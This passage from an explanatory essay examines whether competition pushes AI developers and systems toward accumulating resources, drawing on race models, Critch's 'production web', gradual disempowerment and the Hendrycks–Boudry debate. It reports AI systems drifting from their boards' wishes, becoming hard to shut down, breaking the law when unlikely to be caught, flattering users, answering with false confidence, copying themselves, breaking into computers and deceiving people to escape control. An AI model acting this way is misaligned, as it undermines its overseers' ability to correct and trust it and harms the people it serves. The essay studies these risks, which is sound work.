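If its rival races, a developer does better by 25 if it races too, however bad the catastrophe would be, because its expected loss from catastrophe is the same either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies this reasoning to the race for AGI. If the loss from a catastrophe is 80, racing is also better against a rival that stays out, so both developers race and get −15 when they could have had 0.

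In the Chicago model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, extra resources can lower risk because firms put some of them into safety, but above it they raise risk. The flow of money to successful developers could therefore raise or lower risk. It gives the survivors more to spend, but if it also drives out weaker developers, the smaller number of firms makes the race safer. Whether today's handful of frontier developers exceeds the critical number depends on the size of the prize and of the danger, and nobody has measured either.

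*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses illustrative numbers to model how much competition speeds up AI development. The model covers the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common limit on research chosen to maximise their joint payoff. Most of the extra risk from racing comes from the contest to arrive first, at least when Gan assumes that full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. However, he took the 18 months from a published scenario and set the strength of the contest to produce that speed, so his results can't be evidence that real labs race this hard.

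Rivals sometimes hold back even in theoretical models. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research catches up at a steady rate. Both firms pause if they are level with each other and only slightly ahead of what is safe, but both race if they are far ahead of it.

These models explain why developers rush better than they explain why developers accumulate resources. Compute in Gan's model doubles every six months whatever the labs do, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues treat each firm's resources as given. Neither model includes the feedback in which a developer that wins customers can then buy more chips, so the evidence for it has to come from cases like Anthropic's.

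### Are the payoffs those of a race?

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts doubts that going fast serves the developers at all (Grace, 2026). She grants that they are racing and that they call it a race, but argues that people can compete fiercely at something that wins them no prize. She compares developers to cities hauling wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can get one. The cities don't know whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers, and a city gains nothing by being first if its horse is full of soldiers.

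The column of the table in which a catastrophe costs 120 partly supports her case. There, a developer does better by racing only if its rival races. Her case becomes stronger if each additional racer adds danger. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% with one developer racing and 75% with two. If its rival races, a developer then gets −47.5 or −77.5 by racing, depending on the cost of catastrophe, and −40 or −60 by staying out, so staying out is better in both cases.

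But developers act on what they believe the payoffs are. When a catastrophe means a loss of 120 and the risk stays at 50%, two developers who each expect the other to race will both race, so both expectations will come true. Some influential people hold such beliefs. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online post that disputes the usual framing, quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 warning that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind".

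Selection can preserve a developer's mistaken belief that it must win. A developer with this belief raises money and orders chips now, while any catastrophe comes later and falls on everyone. A more cautious rival may have the better strategy and still end up with less compute. The claim about the industry depends only on how developers behave, so Grace's objection does little to weaken it. The objection matters more to whether anyone could stop the accumulation, because developers who race out of a mistaken belief could slow down if they came to see the payoffs differently. Grace worries that talk of a race discourages people from trying to coordinate, because it makes the other side look immovable.

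### Cheaper answers, bigger bills

Competition also rewards developers for using less compute, and they have made rapid progress. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question for OpenAI's o3 to score 75% on a PhD-level science exam. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for about 0.04 cents a question. That is a 750-fold drop, compared with less than 50-fold at the average rate.

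If customers had kept asking for the same work at the same quality, the industry's need for compute would have fallen sharply. Better chips explain only part of the 13-fold fall in cost, since a dollar spent on chips buys about 1.5 times as much performance each year. Dividing 13 by 1.5 leaves a factor of nearly 9 for other causes, including better software, smaller models and lower profit margins. Even if using less computation accounted for only half of that factor, the same work would have needed less than a quarter of the compute a year later.

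Total compute use has risen despite gains in efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grew about 2.6-fold in a year, and that demand for tokens has been growing about tenfold a year while supply has been growing three- to fourfold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this a classic Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Efficiency reduces total consumption only if demand grows by less than the saving on each task.

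One reason demand has grown faster than the savings is that customers move to better models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of achieving a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, while the price of running the best available models rose three- to eighteenfold. Efficiency also gives developers a reason to keep training. Models that run on a single consumer graphics chip match the best models' performance within about a year, and Epoch AI infers that a company will struggle to keep its advantage at a fixed level of capability. It has to build a better model or offer some other service.

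This growth may not last. You and Bye suggest that coding agents may have produced a one-off burst of adoption and that the market may mature as others have. If the market matured while costs kept falling this quickly, efficiency gains could start to reduce the industry's total use of compute. Financing also limits growth. Clawdbytes reports an estimate that sustaining fourfold annual growth in compute would require capital spending to more than double every year, starting from $1 trillion in 2027.

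Investors already reward restraint to some extent. In April 2026 Axios contrasted Anthropic's spending discipline with OpenAI's aggressive buying of compute, and cited a Bloomberg report that this buying had weakened demand for OpenAI's shares. On that evidence, the covariance between heavy spending and funding was negative for a while. But Anthropic used its advantage to expand, and by November its compute spending was growing faster than OpenAI's.

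## Could cooperative AI systems and well-meaning companies still cause it together?

Some outcomes depend very little on who makes the decisions. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, uses this idea to describe a catastrophe in which companies and their AI systems mostly do what their owners ask and humanity dies out anyway. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) focuses on processes that are agent-agnostic in this sense and also robust, meaning that they stay on course when disturbed.

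Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. Different people lead at different times, so it doesn't depend on a particular leader. Critch adds that talking one person out of going can be harder than talking the whole group into going somewhere else. The walkers all want to reach the restaurant, however, whereas in the cases that worry Critch, each agent has its own goal and together they produce an outcome none of them chose.

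### The production web

Critch's main story starts with a new algorithm that combines language skills with planning.

1. Competing technology companies use the algorithm to sell "management assistants". This software studies a firm's cash flows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work.
2. Firms that keep making decisions the old way fall behind, so the software spreads through almost every industry.
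3. Highly automated firms in materials, construction, property and utilities trade more and more with one another, because they make deals faster. Together with robotic manufacturers, they form a "production web" that can run without input from anyone outside it.
4. One of these firms develops software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most firms in the web have replaced all their workers and paid them generously to retire.
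5. The firms adopt digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail. It is hard to show a court that anyone is suffering harm, since consumers are getting abundant goods at very low prices.
6. Even the firms' boards can't tell whether the firms are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone is sure that something is wrong, the facilities are well defended and people rely on them for basic needs.
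7. The firms gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

Critch credits a precursor, the "ascended economy" that the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described in 2016, in which a self-contained network of companies operates without people and gradually comes to disregard their values. For example, an automated mine could sell ore to an automated robot factory in exchange for robots, and neither would need a human customer. Critch adds that it matters little which agents take which steps toward such an economy.

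He makes the point by retelling the story with the roles swapped, and every version ends the same way. In one, engineers automate their jobs first and managers follow. In another, banks automate to keep up with the firms, and governments demand detailed reports on spending. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to follow or lose importance.

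The order of automation makes little difference. Suppose a new product takes ten weeks of management and ten weeks of engineering, and automation cuts either job to one week. A firm that automates management first goes from 20 weeks to 11, which makes it 1.8 times as fast. Engineering then takes ten of the 11 weeks, and automating it cuts the total to two, which makes the firm another 5.5 times as fast. The speedups are the same if the firm automates engineering first. Whichever job people still do becomes the bottleneck, so the reward for automating it rises.

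Critch describes competitive pressure as a control loop, which corrects departures from a course as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. A firm that keeps its human engineers loses sales to faster firms until it either automates or closes. In the terms of the Price equation, closures are selection and firms' switches to automation are transmission. The loop is robust because both raise the average level of automation. Unlike a thermostat, which stops heating at a set temperature, nothing in Critch's story stops competition from pushing automation past the level that suits people.

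The variants illustrate robustness but don't prove it, since Critch wrote the same ending for all of them. They also all assume that governments and banks fall behind the firms. He says it doesn't matter how or when, "only that they fall behind eventually". A reader who ranked the post among the most important on AI risk still doubted another assumption, that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can rebel. Such friction would slow the loop, but it would have to last as long as the pressure to stop the loop entirely.

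### The people who buy the chips

The AI industry is full of goal-directed people and companies, so it may seem odd to look there for a process without agents. Anthropic planned its $50 billion investment in computing infrastructure. Executives forecast demand, lenders studied the contracts, and the people involved expected to make money. If the industry accumulates compute because people plan to, then goal-directed agents are causing the accumulation.

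The expansion could continue even if any one participant were replaced. If Anthropic's chief executive had refused to expand, customers would have taken their work to OpenAI or Google, which would have needed more chips to do it. Investors could have pressed for a new chief executive or backed a rival. Similarly, when xAI rented out its Colossus capacity to Anthropic, the chips kept running under a different developer.

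Critch regards explanations based on agents and on processes as compatible, just as chemistry and biology can both describe the human body. An executive's plan explains why a company bought particular chips, while competition explains why nearly all companies' plans are similar and why a new executive would probably make a similar one.

This reply works for replacing one person at a time. If most lenders lost confidence at once, growth would slow no matter who ran the companies. With only a few large developers, one departure could also matter more than it would in a market with thousands of firms. Some people do plan for the growth of the whole industry, because a company that sells chips to every developer gains from it, but that company's next chief executive would want the same growth.

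The reply is therefore enough to defend the industry-level claim, which requires only that the industry's direction not depend on any one planner. It doesn't support the model-level claim, because whether executives are replaceable is not evidence of how AI models behave. It supports half of the harm claim, that the accumulation is hard to stop, but gives no reason to think it works against human interests.

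### Why would aligned firms stop serving their owners?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, challenged Critch's account of the harm in comments on the post. Critch had written that each firm in the web roughly aims to maximise production. Christiano asked why any firm would have that goal if its AI systems served its shareholders. He argued that a firm with aligned AI would also automate, trade with the web and produce as efficiently as possible, and would then pass the proceeds to its owners to spend on whatever they valued.

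He argued that competition may predict how much firms invest but not how people eventually use the returns. He also asked why an aligned AI chief executive wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading. If food and oxygen were running short, an aligned system should work as hard to secure them as other systems were working to build factories.

Critch answered with a story about the board. At first the directors meet regularly with the automated chief executive to check that its decisions match what they want. These meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it to act without them more and more often. Even if it warns them that its decisions will then match their wishes less well, they tell it to go ahead. Every board wants the others to stop doing this, but a board that stopped alone would leave its company slower than its competitors, and the boards never reach an agreement.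 Critch sees this as a failure of bargaining. The boards are like the two developers who both race even though both would be better off staying out.

Critch and Christiano also use "aligned" differently. Critch complained that Christiano treated alignment as all-or-nothing, when it is a matter of degree. He warned against rounding a number close to 1 up to exactly 1, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. That arithmetic describes a company only if small errors compound and nobody corrects them. The two disagree about whether the board in Critch's story could still correct them after giving up its meetings.

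Christiano replied that a system is plainly misaligned if it keeps him happy with each decision while drifting further from what he really wants. He said that preventing this is a central aim of alignment research, so the story can't show what happens once that research has succeeded. Part of the dispute is about the word "misaligned". Both could accept the same sequence of events, but Christiano would blame the design of the automated chief executive, while Critch would blame the lack of an agreement between boards.

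Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, thought the stories contained ordinary misalignment, the kind that could occur with one AI system and one owner. She wrote that the management assistants are not aligned with their own users' goals. Critch's text supports her, since it describes the firms' true objectives as "large and opaque networks of parameters" that training shaped to produce good business results. When Christiano quoted this passage, Critch said he would have called the firms imperfectly aligned but was willing to say "misaligned".

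Kosoy accepted that AI systems serving different people could interact in a way that leaves everyone worse off, and Critch said that this was what he had in mind. But she thought that people with aligned AI could use it to help design systems that cooperate. Rohin Shah, who summarised the debate for his *Alignment Newsletter*, concluded that the story needs failures of both alignment and coordination, and would be much less plausible if either were missing. Critch agreed, which is a significant concession because it means that well-meaning companies with thoroughly aligned AI would probably not bring about this particular outcome.

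### What human values cost

Christiano also argued that owners who care only about growth would gain on everyone else very slowly, if at all. He estimated that if a person saves 95% of their income in an economy where the average is 99%, their share of the economy will have fallen by about half by the time it has grown 10,000-fold.

A simple model gives an even smaller loss. Suppose wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income that its owner saves. If the economy grows by a factor $G$ and an owner's growth rate is lower than the economy's by a fraction $d$, the owner's wealth grows by $G^{1-d}$. The owner therefore keeps a fraction

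$$\frac{G^{1-d}}{G} = G^{-d}$$

of the original share. In Christiano's example $d$ is about 0.04, so the owner keeps 69% of that share. The table shows what happens with larger sacrifices.

| Reduction in growth rate | Part of original share kept | Growth in owner's wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 69% | 6,900-fold |
| 10% | 40% | 4,000-fold |
| 30% | 6% | 630-fold |
| 50% | 1% | 100-fold |

Critch agreed that supporting people takes very few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early period, when he thought firms and countries could gain a real advantage by ignoring human values. Christiano's 4% covers what people consume, but not the time that human oversight takes. The boards in Critch's story give up meetings to save that time. If oversight halved a firm's growth rate, its owners would be in the bottom row. Nobody has measured how much oversight will slow companies once AI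 systems run them, and most of this disagreement depends on that number.

Owners in the bottom row are still 100 times richer than when they started. A falling share hurts owners most when they want something in fixed supply, such as land, because other buyers can outbid them. Christiano pointed out that taxes usually move far more than a few per cent from savers to spenders. He expected any harm to people from competition to come from war or insecure property rights rather than a slow loss of market share.

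Critch tried to show where a larger advantage might come from. In his hypothetical example, two cultures both want to preserve human values, but a group that cares mainly about efficient business emerges in one and makes it more productive. The other culture keeps up by copying the group's methods. The efficiency-minded parts of both cultures then cooperate easily, because they want the same simple thing, and eventually overwhelm the people they were supposed to serve.

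Christiano asked for an example of this cooperation, using American and Chinese widget makers. An American firm that gives its know-how to Chinese rivals will earn less than one that charges for it, so competition should eliminate the firm that gives it away. Critch suggested that two firms might charge each other lower prices if both gained, but Christiano's point is stronger, because the pressure that is supposed to favour producers over everyone else also hurts producers that give up profit to help one another.

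Carl Shulman, who joined the discussion, thought that governments would intervene. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion of the world's $130 trillion in output, and China produced more than $14 trillion. These states regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction. If their AI advisers were even roughly honest, leaders would learn that they were going to die along with everyone else. There are also few enough major powers that they could strike a deal.

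Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would gradually give up control this century until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single system at no more than about 3%. By 2024 he had raised his estimate for gradual loss of control ending in extinction to 50%. These figures are his personal judgements.

### Gradual disempowerment

Critch's story ends when firms no longer need to keep people happy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people largely because they need them. American consumers' spending equals about 70% of the country's economic output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This dependence may do more than voting and boycotts to keep institutions in line, yet go unnoticed because no society has ever been without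 it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI did most of the work in every country, governments would have less reason to look after people, even if no AI system was trying to gain power. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, because they need their citizens' taxes less and so can ignore their citizens more.

They apply Critch's competitive loop to institutions as well as companies. A firm with strict human oversight loses to firms without it, and a country that keeps people in charge of its army or economic planning risks falling behind its rivals. They also explain why one institution may not be able to rescue another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and gives the money to people who have lost their jobs. Those people now depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. The payments protect their income but leave them more vulnerable if the government's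 priorities change.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of harm. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in the economy. Nearly all economic activity could eventually go into AI operations, such as building vast computing infrastructure for purposes that mean nothing to people. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

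In the most detailed criticism, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson argues that the convincing versions of the story either need misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. Even if wages disappear, he expects the income to go to people, because they own the companies and the machines. Their AI systems can invest it as skilfully as anyone else's. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it.

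Davidson accepts that this would make ownership extremely concentrated and leave most citizens with little influence. He doesn't see why it would disempower the owners too. A few dozen people control the leading governments and AI companies. If they had truthful AI, it would warn them that they were about to lose everything, and a group that small ought to be able to agree to stop. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans by well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

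Kulveit replied that ownership is less secure than it looks, because property rights exist only while a state enforces them and it is hard to buy a share of a whole economy that is changing radically. One of his co-authors added that people who lose their savings today can still work, but people who live entirely on their investments may starve if they lose them.

Kulveit also doubted that a few dozen people control large institutions. He thought leaders often serve their institutions more than they control them. His example was the British tax authority, which still collects revenue in the king's name although the king no longer decides how to spend it. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, his son James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave up their remaining power partly because they had seen what happened to others. The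 history of the monarchy therefore fits a violent takeover at least as well as a gradual one.

The most important reply came from another co-author, who expects safe AI to perform much worse than unsafe AI. In that case, researchers could know how to align AI while competition kept companies from doing it. This accepts Davidson's point that the disaster needs misaligned AI, but makes competition the cause of the misalignment. Davidson tried to write the strongest version of the story himself, with about 20 frontier companies, customers who prefer flattering AI to truthful AI, and leaders who can't verify one another's promises. He found it more coherent than he had expected, though still less worrying than AI that actively seeks power.

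Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse, and that people in them slide toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although organised groups have often resisted or redirected new technologies. This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss revolt and suggest that governments with AI surveillance could stop it before it began. But until governments had such surveillance, they would still need human police, soldiers and officials, and people who were losing their jobs would have a motive to resist and some power to do it.

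### How far the harm claim gets

The early steps of the harm claim hold up well. Competition gives companies a reason to remove human checks that slow them down, and Critch's critics hardly dispute this. Shulman himself named competitive pressure as the main reason anyone would give poorly aligned AI enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. Most people would also plausibly lose bargaining power if their work lost its value. Davidson accepts that much, and the loss would be a serious harm even if nobody went hungry.

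The argument is less convincing when it claims that owners and political leaders lose control too. They have the most to lose and the best advice, and there are few of them. They would all fail only if their AI misled them or served them badly, or if they saw the danger and still couldn't agree. The last step, in which the economy consumes what people need to stay alive, requires that failure to continue for years while the damage becomes obvious. This step is the hardest to believe if the AI is well aligned, because keeping people alive would by then cost a tiny part of a vastly larger economy.

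These stories also require more capable AI than some versions of the selection argument do. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry worry about systems with no more intelligence than a virus. The production web requires programs that together can replace people in almost every job, including management and engineering, though no single program has to match a human at everything. The web also contains goal-directed agents, since its management software makes plans, but none of them plans the final outcome.

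Critch wanted to show that the structure of competition could cause a catastrophe, whatever each AI system was like. That seems right for the industry's growing demand for resources. But whether competition would kill everyone, including the AI systems' owners, depends a great deal on whether the systems do what their owners want.

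## Would competition favour obedient models or resource-seeking ones?

Hendrycks thinks that competition will favour selfish AI. He calls an AI system selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own information, such as its code or habits, often in ways that harm others. The system doesn't have to intend to do so. For example, a lion that kills another male's cubs has more cubs of his own, because their mother is ready to mate again sooner. The behaviour spreads even though lions don't know about genes. An AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless can be selfish in the same sense.

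His argument begins with companies weakening their safety measures. As in Critch's story about the boards, companies that keep checking an AI's work fall behind those that stop. If an AI has successfully written advertisements from detailed briefs for a year, the company using it may simply ask it for a new campaign, and give it a bank account and the power to hire people.

Hendrycks believes that AI developers have been trading safety for performance for decades. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself. It was much stronger and could also learn other games, but its developers could no longer inspect the reasons for its moves. This history shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but it doesn't show that the systems became selfish,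 since AlphaZero doesn't pursue anything outside the game it is playing.

If one company tells its agent not to break the law and a less scrupulous company tells its agent not to get caught breaking it, the second agent can do everything the first can and a little more. Hendrycks expects the second agent to perform better overall, even if it seldom uses the extra freedom. This reasoning resembles Benson-Tilsen and Soares's inequality, in which adding options never makes an agent's best plan worse.

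But a constraint can also give an agent more options, because people trust it with more. A shop owner gives the safe keys to an employee who would never steal, and a bank might give account access only to an agent that strictly obeys the law. Looser constraints are an advantage only if customers can't tell which agents have them, or don't mind.

Companies then copy the agents that did best, and the traits behind their success spread. Hendrycks includes self-preservation among these traits. A company is more likely to switch off an AI that is easy to remove than one so entangled in its daily work that removal would be disruptive. After enough of these decisions, most of the remaining systems are hard to remove, even though none of them tried to make removal difficult.

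Selfishness in this sense doesn't always mean gathering resources. Hendrycks points out that an agent may spread faster by giving up some of its power and resources to create other agents like itself. He also counts charming AI companions and addictive apps as selfish. So he could be right about selfishness even if models never tried to get more compute.

### What breeders choose

*The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, is the most developed reply. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection but deny that this implies AI will be selfish. They think Hendrycks defines selection broadly enough to include dog breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for selection without a breeder.

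They borrow a framework from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. He compares evolving populations along several dimensions, including how accurately parents' traits are copied, whether small changes have small effects on fitness, and how far success depends on an individual's own traits instead of luck. Typical wild animals are clear cases of Darwinian evolution. Growing empires are marginal cases, because they have no clear moment of reproduction.

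The philosophers Boudry and Friederich consider AI development far from a clear case of natural selection, partly because developers copy across lineages. An animal inherits its genes from its parents, but an AI developer can take ideas from any rival that publishes them. Developers can also redesign a system from scratch instead of changing it gradually. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens as lineages mix.

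Copying across lineages is weak protection, however. Bacteria also pass genes between lineages, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, and they still evolve resistance to drugs. If a behaviour brings in money, rivals that copy it will spread it faster than the original developer could, so it may become universal.

Foresight makes a bigger difference. Engineers try changes they expect to work, and people decide which results to keep. Boudry and Friederich consider control over what is kept more important, and they compare it to domestication. They count a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats barely meet this criterion, because most choose their own mates.

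People have bred many kinds of dog to be meek and obedient, and have killed dogs that attacked humans or prevented those dogs from breeding. This selection met Lewontin's conditions, yet it produced the opposite of selfishness. According to this argument, AI models are in the same position because their developers decide what to build, test and release. GPT-4 did not compete in the wild and produce GPT-5 as an altered copy of itself.

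Not everyone accepts this account of domestication. In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) argue that domestic species arose from a wider range of relationships than human control alone, and that no earlier definition reliably separates domestic populations from others. Boudry and Friederich could drop the word "domestication" and keep their main point that the traits of future AI depend on who decides which systems to copy and what those people want.

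Domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, just as some breeders want vicious dogs. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that if an army repeatedly chose the AI weapons that killed most effectively, those systems would be fully domesticated and very dangerous.

### Are the breeders free to choose?

Hendrycks had already addressed the comparison with breeding in an appendix, arguing that people who seem to be in control often choose what competition forces them to choose. If a manager adopts the most profitable AI because the company would otherwise fail, competition has effectively determined the choice. On this view, nearly all commercial AI development is natural selection, and a developer that breeds selfishness out of its models will lose to one that doesn't.

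Aviation is Boudry and Friederich's best counterexample. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers, regulators and courts punish airlines that neglect safety. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements that followed helped bankrupt the company. Nuclear power has also become safer, although critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would lower its safety standards.

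These cases show that competition does not always erode safety. Its effect depends on what customers and governments reward, which determines the sign of the covariance in the Price equation. But a plane crash is unusually easy to notice, and it kills the airline's own customers. If an AI agent slightly overcharges a million customers, or helps its user by harming a stranger, the company that deploys it may face no consequences.

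Boudry and Friederich discuss two other differences between AI and older technologies. AI can go wrong in many more ways than a reactor, so regulators will struggle to list the dangers in advance. Engineers also understand large AI models far less well than aircraft. They reply that breeders knew nothing about genes for most of history. They claim only that breeding in ignorance isn't blind in the way that favours selfishness. They don't claim that it is safe, and they mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene.

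### What training rewards

Eric Drexler, who writes about the prospects of advanced AI, argues in *The Resource Frame* that training preserves whatever improves performance on a task. The algorithm keeps parameter values that reduce error, and researchers keep designs and methods that produce useful models, but neither kind of selection rewards a system for continuing to exist.

Drexler concludes that AI models have no built-in drive to survive or acquire resources. An animal that dies leaves no more offspring, so evolution has tied all of its abilities to survival. But developers can delete a model and still use what they learned from building it. Many AI products also consist of several models that run briefly and then stop, so it is unclear what would be preserving itself.

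He makes two exceptions. Models learn from text by people who want power and money, so they can imitate such people when the context calls for it. He also lists companies' profit maximisation as one way goal-directed or self-preserving behaviour might still arise. He thinks developers can correct such behaviour more easily than a drive that underlies everything a system does.

Drexler's argument is persuasive against the idea that AI will inherit an animal's will to live, but weaker against the selection argument, which doesn't require one. Training may not favour either of two models that do equally well on every task. But if one sells more of its developer's services, and the developer builds the next model from it, the tendency to sell still spreads.

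*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, an August 2026 paper by Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, predicts that selection will tend to make AI submissive and sycophantic rather than selfish. Living things have to keep taking in food and repairing themselves, and natural selection has given them drives that make them do it. An AI model has no such drives. If the electricity fails, it stops, and data centre staff restore the supply. Heylighen argues that people select AI for its usefulness to them, which favours models that submit to their users, flatter them and agree with them too readily.

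Submissive AI can still hurt people. Heylighen cites reports that chatbots have encouraged users' delusions, and that some of those users became psychotic or killed themselves. Drexler, who has a similar worry, compares the danger to social media, where algorithms held people's attention, as companies had selected them to do, and caused addiction and polarisation.

Flattery also shows that a model can be both obedient and resource-seeking. If a chatbot's flattery keeps people subscribed, and the developer therefore trains the next model to flatter too, the flattery brings in money and spreads as a result. Honest usefulness brings in money in the same way, but that isn't a concern. The model-level claim is therefore worth arguing about only when a model's habits gain resources in ways its customers would reject if they could see everything it was doing.

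### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry took up the dispute in *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction and decide what counts as success, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment.

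Tierra, a computer simulation, is an example of the second kind. Small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, without anyone choosing the winners. Some programs evolved into parasites that exploited others, and then new parasites evolved that exploited the first ones. These programs gathered compute with little or no intelligence, but they were confined to a sealed environment that researchers had built.

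Müller, Steels and Szathmáry agree with Maarten Boudry, who co-wrote *The Selfish Machine?*, that general intelligence is the wrong threshold to watch. The three say that a more critical milestone may be the point at which AI becomes complex enough to keep evolving greater complexity. They disagree with Boudry about how close AI development has come to being an ecosystem.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is an experimental system that improves coding agents. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the new version on programming problems. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see such methods as moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people still decide what succeeds because they chose the programming problems.

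The three scientists object to the domestication analogy mainly because people select different traits in AI than they did in animals. Farmers bred animals for milk or fur, which did not affect the farmers' ability to control them, whereas developers breed AI for cognitive ability. People can control animals because of their own superior cognitive ability. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research summarises the worry as AI becoming better at deceiving people and escaping control.

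Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming any harder to control. This is a good reason to doubt that ability alone creates a desire to dominate. But a chess program has no way to interfere with its supervisors, however well it plays, so we can learn little from it about systems that read email, write code and spend money.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also doubt that AI has a breeder in any useful sense. Anyone can download and modify an open-weights model, whose parameter values its developer has published. Even if the developer selected for docility, a social media platform might select for engagement, and criminals might select for skill at hacking. Boudry compares this to the Middle Ages, when thousands of people bred crops and dogs without a central plan. He argues that breeders with different tastes make it less likely that all AI will converge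 on one selfish type.

Many AI buyers do want to see good results at a low price, though, and this shared preference pushes different developers in the same direction. Boudry accepts that selection for engagement could do serious harm, and compares it to tobacco companies making cigarettes more addictive, but he insists that the harm would come from human greed, not blind evolution. That is a reasonable account of who is to blame, but more addictive cigarettes did bring in money at smokers' expense, so his example supports the model-level claim more than it undermines it.

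Boudry submitted a condensed version of his case to PNAS as a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that AI breeders can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic faults. They add that useful systems tend to be harder to control, and that an AI that deceives people gains influence over them, which might help it acquire the means to copy itself.

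In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry agrees that people can judge AI only from the outside, but says this was true of all breeding until recently. He argues that current AI can't really deceive. In his view, a moth's misleading wing pattern counts as deception because the pattern spreads by fooling predators. He sees no such feedback for a language model, because its spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone.

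Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of their answers. As Hendrycks points out, this rewards a model for saying what its raters believe is right, even when they are mistaken. If a confident false answer gets a higher rating than an honest "I don't know", training strengthens the habit of answering with false confidence, and later models may inherit it. Selection can favour this habit even though the model has no idea what it is doing.

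### When AI copies itself

The two sides come closest to agreeing about AI that reproduces without human supervision. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestic animals going feral. They would expect selection to produce the selfishness that Hendrycks predicts if AI systems copied themselves freely, varied, and competed for computing time and money. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), a version of his essay on the PNAS paper, Boudry writes that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

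This concession matters because some AI systems can already copy themselves. Müller and colleagues cite one study in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting and another in which they broke into computers to do so. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but argue that the ability could allow an ecosystem to begin. For that to happen, the copies would also have to differ in ways that they passed on, and keep finding computers to run on.

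Boudry thinks some AI will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases it on purpose. He supports a ban on releasing such systems, but he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently. He would use obedient AI to hunt down feral AI. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. This is some reassurance about extinction, but a parasite can still do great harm to a host that survives.

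The feral case is also the easiest for the philosophers to concede, because nobody is selecting the models. A harder test of their argument is the case where people still choose the models but can't see all the traits they are selecting.

### When buyers can't see the difference

A dog breeder can see which dogs bite, but the buyer of an AI agent often can't tell from the finished work and the bill whether the work is correct or whether the agent did more than the job required. Hendrycks therefore lists appearing useful, separately from being useful, as a trait that can spread. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* describes a related problem, Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. For instance, teachers judged by exam results start teaching to the exam.

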